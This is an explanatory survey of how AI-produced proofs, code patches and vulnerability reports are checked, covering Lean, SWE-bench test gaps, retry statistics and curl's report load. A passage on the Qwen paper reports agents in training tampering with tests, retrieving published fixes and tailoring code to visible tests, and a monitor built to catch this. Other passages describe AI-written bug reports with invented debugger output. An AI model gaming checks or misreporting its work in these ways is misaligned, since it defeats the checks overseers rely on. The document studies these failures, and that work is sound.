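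Work on an explanation began at once. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) offers a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen simpler claims but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. Rubinstein also describes a much shorter Lean proof that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude and posted on 25 November. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000.

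Cutting a long argument this drastically would normally introduce mistakes, and somebody would have to read the new version as carefully as the old one. Here the theorem statements were identical, so Rubinstein only had to rerun the machine checks. Six kernels accepted the compact edition after five hours. Any rewrite that broke the proof would fail the check, so Alpöge's colleagues could let Claude rewrite it as aggressively as they liked.

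Lean doesn't check the guide, so a number theorist has to read it to find out whether it makes the argument clear. The guide could also fail to match what the Lean code does. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a warning about this from the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof for one of OpenAI's announced results, on the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the accompanying written proof. The written proof can contain an error even when the theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, so a reader who learns the method from the written version may learn something false.

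### Proofs in ordinary prose

On the day Alpöge released the code, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a different proposed proof by Alessandro Masullo, a 940-page draft written without AI. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to show the draft to enough people before announcing it. Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and given extensive feedback, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far.

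Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had been in touch about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready.

Masullo and Alpöge were trying to prove the same hypothesis, so the specification was equally clear in both cases. But a reader of Masullo's draft has to decide whether each step follows from the previous ones, and a mathematician writing for other mathematicians leaves a lot unsaid. An expert had spent months on the draft without settling whether the proof worked.

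AI models clearly made it easier to find problems, which helps mostly with rejecting a proof. Once someone points to the page with a bad step, others can check that step without reading the other 939 pages. If the models had found nothing, readers would have become somewhat more confident in the proof, but this would have been much weaker evidence than the result from the kernel. AI models can also object to steps that are correct or only need an extra line of explanation, so a mathematician has to work out which objections matter.

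STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has the same difficulty with far more papers. In November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If three referees each spend ten hours on a paper, reviewing 800 papers takes 24,000 hours and reviewing 1,665 takes almost 50,000. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

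The committee responded with experimental rules that shift some of the work of checking back to authors. Nobody may submit more than five papers, so people who can generate dozens have to judge for themselves which are worth a referee's time. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so authors have a reason to check their proofs first, because submitting a broken one could embarrass them. Outsiders can also look for errors, as they did with Masullo's draft.

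Each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Preparing one might take a day if the author understands the proof and much longer if not, while a referee can watch it in minutes. The video is good evidence of whether the author understands the proof, but weaker evidence of whether the proof is right, because people can clearly and sincerely explain an argument that contains a mistake. An author may also be unable to explain a correct proof, as Alpöge couldn't have explained all of his on 20 November. The rule makes sense for a conference that wants its authors to understand their results, but the results still need to be checked.

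Authors could do more of the checking themselves by supplying a Lean proof. Taylor has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. Lean's kernel could then check the proof, but referees would still have to compare the formal statement with the paper and decide whether the result was interesting enough to accept.

### Why the check was cheap

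The Riemann hypothesis had a complete specification, because one line of Lean and the definitions behind it defined exactly what would count as success. Alpöge's code was also a certificate, because it contained every step in a form that a machine could check. Masullo's draft had the specification but no certificate. The OpenAI papers whose code leaves out the main theorem have a certificate for the wrong specification. A software test suite has a milder form of that problem, since it usually covers only part of what the software must do.

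With a machine check, an agent can be very unreliable and still be worth using. Suppose a theorem would take a mathematician 1,000 hours to prove, each attempt by an agent is equivalent to one hour of that work, and each machine check is equivalent to another six minutes. By the break-even formula from GDPval, the agent saves time if it succeeds more than 0.11% of the time, or about once in 900 attempts. Failed attempts are loud errors, because the kernel rejects them. The loss from unnoticed errors hardly affects the decision to use the agent, provided that an expert has read the statement once and judged it correctly.

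This works only for someone who already knows which statement they want proved. If a mathematician asks an agent to find something interesting about prime numbers, Lean can confirm that each of a thousand new theorems is true, but the mathematician still has to read them to find out whether any are interesting.

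## Code that passes its tests

Most software comes with tests that run in seconds or minutes, but unlike Lean's kernel, they check only part of what the work must achieve. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the answer the test's writer expected. For example, a test for a function that counts the days between two dates might supply 1 March and 4 March and require the answer 3. A collection of tests is called a test suite, and a large project's suite can contain thousands of tests. Developers rerun the suite whenever they change the code, and a failure usually means that something has stopped working.

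The date function could pass this test and still be wrong in leap years. The suite would reveal the error only if someone had included a date in late February.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The task was to change how Django hands over a database password, using a method that accepts only text. The existing test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written changes passed even though they left out the step that converts other kinds of password into text. They would fail for anyone who had stored the password as a number.

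### How SWE-bench Verified marks a change

The Django task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and describes how it is graded in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An AI model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a human developer fixed it, then writes a change without seeing the tests. The change must pass both the tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the tests that passed before and should still pass.

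In the real projects, a change also needs approval from a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code. The maintainer reads the change and either merges it into the project or asks for revisions.

### What maintainers thought of the code

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how well the tests predict the maintainer's decision. It had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the maintainers were from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any change came from.

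The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. They thought these changes were on average about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. The adjustment assumes that a maintainer is as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one.

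After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate for AI changes was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke other code. A third group worked but had poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards. The mix changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing changes didn't do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's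 code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

A change that doesn't fix the bug is a false pass by anyone's standard, but untidy code is one only for people who care about tidiness. Developers who have to maintain the code for ten years have good reason to care, while someone who needs a script to run once might not.

METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact numbers are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

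Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise it after feedback, as human developers usually can, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewing the code also couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised some human changes that their own projects had merged. METR simplified the review in the models' favour by telling maintainers to ignore whether a change included new tests, which projects often require.

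The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But better evaluation results don't by themselves show how much of the models' code a maintainer would merge. The acceptance rate is probably higher now than it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps much higher.

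### Other evidence on tests and merging

Other researchers have studied how often code that passes its tests still malfunctions. Yu and colleagues wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, produced by 30 leading agents. Of these, 2,184, or about 20%, failed the new tests. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Of the 100 failed changes the researchers examined, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

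Some of the new tests were too strict, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them for 53 of the 500 problems. Without those problems, the rejected share is about 15%. The original suites for 251 problems had let through at least one change that the stronger tests caught. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites a lower count by Rajan, who found that the tests for 28.5% of the benchmark's problems accept an incorrect change. Such counts depend on how thoroughly the suites are checked, so they give only a minimum for the number of suites with gaps.

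Tests submitted with an agent's own change may be even less informative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may confirm that the program still gives the right answers, but they can't show that it runs faster.

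A project's decision to merge a change isn't a perfect standard either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes in which agents reorganised existing Python code. Projects merged 73.5% of them, and many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags likely errors and bad style.

Reviewers seem to know that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that code is good, especially when an AI wrote it. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 86% of respondents were willing to accept a human's clean-up of code without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks, compared with 74% for an AI's clean-up. The gap was larger for documentation and new tests. The survey measured stated attitudes, so it doesn't show that the AI code was worse, but it suggests that people will spend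 longer reviewing it.

### Tests that reject good work

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because many of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions and because models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 problems.

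In one flawed problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code was ignoring some information about data types. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the human developer wrote as part of the fix. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution fails if it uses a different one. In another problem, the human developer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests.

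METR found this problem much less often. Its maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them. But METR didn't pick those changes at random, and OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably between the two.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts its recommendation. Overly strict tests were again a common fault, but some tests checked too little, so incomplete work passed. Human reviewers identified insufficient checking as the most common issue in 9.4% of the tasks.

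According to VentureBeat, an audit by the company Datacurve found that SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve stands to benefit from this comparison, used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct, and sampled only 30 tasks from each benchmark. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that carefully written tests can be much more accurate.

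A false rejection is less dangerous to an agent's user than a false pass because the rejection stops the work, but it still wastes time. Either the agent retries a task it had already completed, or a developer has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. The agent might also make good code worse to satisfy a bad test.

### Retrying until something passes

Running tests takes little effort, so an agent can keep trying until an attempt passes. This works well with Lean, where a wrong proof never passes, but some attempts that pass ordinary tests are wrong.

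Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are right (w = 0.3). All the right ones pass the tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones, which means that the detection share (d) is 0.9. Out of 100 attempts, 30 are right and pass, and seven of the 70 wrong ones also pass. The share of accepted attempts that are right is therefore:

w/(w + (1 − w)(1 − d)) = 0.3/0.37 ≈ 81%

If an attempt fails the tests, the agent makes another one with the same chances. Allowing up to five attempts instead of one raises the chance that the user gets code that passes from 37% to 90%, but the code that passes is still right 81% of the time, however many attempts it took.

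This assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the tasks are fairly easy for the agent, which gets them right 60% of the time, and the other half are impossible for it. The average success rate is still 30%, and with one attempt, accepted work is still right 81% of the time. But the agent soon finishes the easy tasks and keeps retrying the impossible ones, where the only thing that can ever pass is a wrong answer. The share of accepted work that is right then falls as the limit on attempts rises:

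| Attempts allowed per task | All tasks equally hard | Half easy, half impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 81% | 66% |
| No limit | 81% | 47% |

An agent that passes the tests only after many failures should arouse more suspicion than one that passes immediately. An easy precaution is to record the number of attempts and send a task to a person after the first few failures.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough, as many people then hoped. They checked solutions to HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming exercises, with its ordinary tests, and used a far more thorough set of tests to find out which solutions were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the ordinary tests. Some were so unreliable that even with unlimited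 attempts they couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty between 0 and 8. With a realistic penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. For weak models and large penalties, it could be zero. In the example above, using accepted work without further review is a mistake if the penalty for a false pass is more than about 4.3 times the value of a correct solution.

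In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) turned these findings into an exact formula that allows for tasks of different difficulty. Real tasks resemble the mixed example more than the uniform one. A small model, Llama-3-8B, solved competition maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help, since different models tend to fail on the same problems.

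Imperfect tests can still save much of the reviewing time, provided that somebody reviews the changes that pass. Suppose a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each attempt and never makes a mistake. Without tests, an agent that is right 30% of the time needs an average of 3.3 reviews, or 50 minutes, to produce one good change. If the person reviews only attempts that pass the tests, it takes 1.2 reviews, or about 19 minutes. At the rate in METR's study, where about half of the test-passing changes were mergeable, it would take two reviews, or 30 minutes.

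### The verification horizon

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Qwen, Alibaba's AI model team, argues that checking a solution used to be easier than producing one, but that with coding agents, producing a complicated solution is no longer difficult and checking it reliably has become the harder problem.

This is true if we compare the time it takes to check a change (R) with the time the agent takes to make it (M). An agent can spend ten minutes on a change that takes a person half an hour to review. But if a developer would have needed a day to write the change, using the agent still saves most of that day. Review taking longer than the agent's work matters more for a team whose agents produce hundreds of changes a day, because the reviewers can't keep up.

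The Qwen team wants checks to be cheap enough to use at scale, faithful to what the user wanted and hard to game. It argues that most existing checks meet only two of these criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but too expensive to use on everything. People often can't say exactly what they want until they see a result that lacks it, so nobody can write all the necessary tests in advance.

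Training widens the gap because it reinforces whatever passes the tests, including tricks. The Qwen team found agents searching the internet for the published fix, tampering with the tests and tailoring code to the tests they could see. In one set of training runs, agents retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would have reinforced retrieving solutions.

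The team countered this with an AI judge that removed tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions, and a monitor that examined the commands an agent had run as well as its final code. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share they passed without cheating rose from 40% to 61%. The team concludes that developers have to keep improving their checks as models get better, because any fixed check eventually stops working.

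Plesner and colleagues argue that training can tolerate checks with error rates above 10%. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, which cites their argument, finds that this depends on how finely the score grades attempts and how robust the training method is. Even where training can tolerate such errors, that doesn't help a user much. Random errors can average out over thousands of training attempts, but a company that merges one faulty change still has the fault in its code.

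### What better tests cost

An obvious remedy is to write better tests, which AI has made much cheaper. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for lines of code that the existing tests never ran. It then generated plausible but wrong fixes that still passed, and wrote more tests to catch them. This cost $4.98 for each problem whose tests they strengthened, or about $1,250 in total. An earlier method had cost $80 per problem.

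The method is laborious, because people had to inspect the results for all 500 problems to find the tests that were too strict. It also needs a correct fix to work from, which a developer who hands a new bug to an agent doesn't have.

Agents find it much harder to write reliable tests without a known fix. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 619 difficult tasks and ran them on more than 82,000 changes by other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong changes, the highest share of any agent, but accepted only 50% of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74% of the wrong changes and accepting 76% of the right ones. If 30% of an agent's attempts are right, about 65% of those that pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be right, compared with about 56% of those that pass Claude Opus 4.8's.

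The benchmark counted a change as right if it passed the official tests, so some of these apparent errors may be faults in those tests. One task concerned a web server that failed to start when its settings listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests ignored it. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests also required an error message if the list was empty, which the official tests don't. The problem description mentions neither requirement. Writing better tests wouldn't resolve this, because somebody responsible for the server has to decide what it should do.

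On more routine work, agents' tests may already be as good as people's. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) uses planted faults to compare tests by Claude and by humans, and finds that Claude's are not weaker. In two of the projects it covers, the tests nearly always came with the code they check. If the same agent writes both, it can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both, and the code will pass. Asking a different agent to write the tests from the original request might help, although the request may still be ambiguous.

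Checking the tests also takes work. Before releasing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, for a total of more than 5,000 reviews. The later audit of 138 problems took at least 828 more reviews and found dozens of faulty problems that the first reviews had missed. Few companies would put as much work into checking the tests for one bug fix.

Tests are reused within a project, though, since a test written for a new feature this week can also catch a change that breaks the feature next year. An agent is therefore easier to use in a project that already has thorough tests, at least for work that shouldn't change what the program does. Existing tests are much less useful for checking whether a new feature does what its users want, and they often miss security flaws.

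The best case is rewriting an existing program, for example in a newer programming language. The old program supplies the expected answer for any input, so a computer can run both versions on a million inputs and flag every difference. Nobody has to decide in advance what the right answers are, as long as the company accepts that the new program will copy the old one's mistakes.

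## Reports of security flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could use to do harm, such as reading another person's data. Ordinary test suites often miss vulnerabilities because developers mostly test the inputs they expect, while attackers look for unexpected ones.

Some claims about flaws in a program are easier to check than others. If someone reports that a photo viewer crashes when it opens a particular file, a developer can check by opening the file. Security researchers call such a file a reproducer, and it serves as a certificate for the claim. The claim that no file can crash the viewer is harder to check, because a developer could open a million files without trouble and still not know whether the next one would crash it.

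A formal proof can sometimes show that a program is free of a particular kind of flaw. Con-leche, one of the programs that checked the Riemann hypothesis proof, comes with a proof that rules out one exactly defined kind of failure. Most software has no such proof, and nobody has written down everything that would count as a flaw in it.

### A dispute about checking in general

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used a similar contrast to argue that checking isn't easier than doing in general. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that only prints "hello", but no method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks people believe checking is easier because they are thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

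Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a customer who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible program. If it isn't obvious whether a program stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help much against a supplier who wants to mislead the customer, because the supplier will look for a program that seems obviously fine but isn't. He argued that it is easier to write secure software than to establish that a given piece of software is secure, because the checker has to cope with any program, including one chosen to fool them.

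Christiano accepted this about software in general, but thought the difficulty came almost entirely from having to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Once somebody points to the flaw, confirming it is usually easy. Christiano thought this was what mattered for delegation, because AI systems can help find the flaws in each other's work.

As evidence, Christiano mentioned a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth objected that people wouldn't notice the counterexamples, since nobody counts a flaw they can't recognise. Christiano answered that anyone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. This is a good answer for software, but not for claims that nobody can test by running something.

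Another commenter pointed out that the customer wants a reason to believe the program has no problems left. People can keep fixing the flaws an AI system finds and having it look again indefinitely without ever getting such a reason.

Christiano is right that confirming a true claim about a flaw usually takes little work, and Wentworth is right that confirming a program is secure takes a lot. Asking for a clearer program works only for new software, because nobody can send back the hundreds of thousands of lines that a long-running project already has. But Christiano's argument concerns correct claims, and a person who receives a report doesn't yet know whether it is correct.

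### False reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations in total, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*. From April 2019 the project offered a bounty for vulnerabilities, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost a little over $100,000. For years, more than 15% of the reports turned out to be right. In 2025 that share fell below 5%.

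AI was a large part of the reason. Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) estimates that about 20% of the submissions in the first half of 2025 were obvious AI "slop", and the maintainers suspected that AI had also produced many of the others. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one such report. The function named as the cause didn't exist, the crash didn't happen, and the output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, was invented.

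A maintainer has to reproduce the crash before relying on the debugger output in a report. If nothing crashes, the maintainer has to work out whether the report is false or the test was set up differently. Dismissing a report properly means showing that the flaw isn't there, which is a smaller version of the hard task of showing that a program has no flaws.

At curl, assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the security team's seven members, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). If a report took four hours of work on average, the team spent about 27 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were right, and 80 hours when 5% were. Someone using an AI model could write a false report in minutes and lose almost nothing if the team rejected it.

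The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no meaningful increase in reports, so the money probably only partly explains the made-up reports.

### Accurate reports in larger numbers

Made-up reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026). Most reports are now accurate but far too long, and they often include a good reproducer. Making a reproducer used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, but now takes a prompt or two.

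This is close to the situation Christiano described, but the maintainers' workload went up. Reports were soon arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. By late October the rate was about ten a day, and Stenberg spent most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them (newsletter *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). If each report took four hours, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

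Stenberg also notes in his slides that better reports take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to understand a plausible one before deciding anything. He quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Assessing them at half an hour each would cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding. Finding the same flaws by hand might have cost far more, so the check-to-do ratio could still be low, but somebody has to pay the $128,000 before fixing anything.

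A flaw reported with a reproducer may still not be a vulnerability. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that uses its AI models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects that sign up. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong.

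So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A reproducer proves that the program misbehaves, but someone must still judge whether the misbehaviour could hurt anyone before calling it a vulnerability. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) describes AI-written reports that combine options in ways no real application is likely to. In others, the fault occurs every time, so any developer whose application triggered it would notice immediately. The curl project was also raising its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the gap.

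The completely wrong report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. If a maintainer had stopped reading carefully because the other reports were mostly accurate, they could have accepted the patch and made curl less secure.

The project can't ignore minor reports. The CVE programme, which gives publicly known vulnerabilities their official numbers, has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to number a real vulnerability, somebody else will. Since 26 October curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public, where outsiders can help to assess them. Stenberg expects this to spread the work over more people, but not to reduce the work per report. Public reporting also gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix comes out.

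### What a nearly clean scan shows

In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model found just one vulnerability (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). This might seem to suggest that curl had very few flaws left, because Anthropic had said Mythos was so good at finding them that it wouldn't release the model to the public yet.

The following month, curl fixed 18 more vulnerabilities in a single release. One of them dated from March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, so it was in the code when Mythos scanned it. A release in October fixed another 24, according to *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026. Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that one of these was of high severity, the first since 2023. Within two days of the release, the team had confirmed five more.

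This supports the commenter's point about repeated searching. Every fix made curl safer, but none of the searches established that few flaws remained. A search that finds nothing is good evidence of that only if it would probably have found a flaw that was there, and nobody knew how likely Mythos was to find a given flaw in curl.

The overlap between searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose two independent searches each find 20 flaws, and ten of these are the same. The second search found half of the flaws that the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the total about 40. Together the searches found 30, leaving about ten undiscovered. If only two flaws had been the same, the estimated total would be 200.

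AI makes this estimate less reliable. Stenberg mentions in his slides that curl gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. Two people using the same model will tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the estimate of how many remain will be too low. Even when the searches are independent, the method can't count a type of flaw that neither search can find.

### Sorting and repair

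Other projects have the same problem. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 vulnerabilities published with CVE numbers in 2026 up to 9 November, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck could trace 442 of them, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

Where the work piles up is easiest to see in the figures that Anthropic (2026) publishes on the flaws its models find in open-source software. These are the totals for 2 November:

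| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported about 29,000 candidates and 6,000 reviews. The models then added almost 9,000 candidates in about the time people took to review a few hundred. Anthropic acknowledges that human review is the limiting step, and part of its response has been to leave the checking to maintainers. They received 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings without an outside check, in some cases at their own request.

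The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate is therefore more comparable to the 91% of curl's reports that identified a real problem than to curl's 11%. Both figures suggest that the models are usually right that something is wrong, but they don't show how often the problem is worth a maintainer's time.

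Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found 217 entries marked as fixed, another 4,866 sent to maintainers and 193 waiting to be sent. The 217 understates the number of repairs, because it is only part of the 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). Those 629 are still only about 12% of the findings reported, but that share should rise, since many of the reports are recent and patches take time.

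VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is harsher. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and marked only 15 more as fixed. Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a second copy of one of its own findings, though VulnCheck takes the jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. The jump shows how much sorting the models' output needs. Each copy may come with a valid reproducer, so the findings have to be compared with each other to tell that they describe the same bug.

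Patches need checking too, and it is relatively hard to check that a patch works. Running the reproducer quickly shows whether the original case still fails, but the patch also has to block every other route to the same flaw without breaking anything else. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the routes, or added code that passed the tests without removing the underlying cause. The sample was small and the vulnerabilities were complex, so the models would probably do better on routine flaws.

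The curl team can usually fix a problem quickly once it has confirmed and understood it. Some of OSS Scanner's suggested patches were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to write the fix. Within two weeks the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems in the batch. But curl has full-time developers, and many open-source projects don't. After each release, outside researchers also run AI models on the new fixes to look for anything the team missed, which can produce more reports to assess.

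Reporters can reduce the burden on maintainers by doing more of the checking before they send a report. KIberblick runs a small AI-assisted search for flaws, and it checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. By its own count, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% of them are now fixed. Checking each finding takes time, so KIberblick can report far fewer flaws than its models could find.

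## Web search answers and research reports

A research agent is an AI system that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes up the result. It can produce a short answer, such as the name of a video game, or a long report on a question such as whether a four-day working week raises productivity. Either may require going through hundreds of pages, but the short answer usually takes much less work to check. Some answers are almost as easy to check as a claimed software flaw, which a developer can test by running the reproducer.

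### Short answers that are hard to find

BrowseComp is a benchmark of about 1,200 difficult search questions with short answers. Jason Wei, who formulated the verifier's law, created it with colleagues in 2025. In one question, the solver must identify a video game released in 1992. The clues include that the first game in its series appeared in a famous book of records, that the third inspired a later sequel, and that the fifth was the first to have a Chinese dub. There are many games to consider, and probably no single page lists all these facts, but once someone suggests a game, a checker can look up each clue separately.

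In October 2025, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured how much easier the checking is. They gave three open models a search tool and counted how often each model used it to find an answer and to check one. The checker was the same model with different instructions. It listed the conditions in the question, searched for evidence on each, and reported the share it had confirmed. These are the average numbers of tool calls per question, with finding first and checking second:

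| Benchmark | GLM-4.5 | K2 | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 75.3 / 18.0 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 32.4 / 11.3 |
| Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp | 48.3 / 9.0 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 17.4 / 10.6 | 6.2 / 5.8 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

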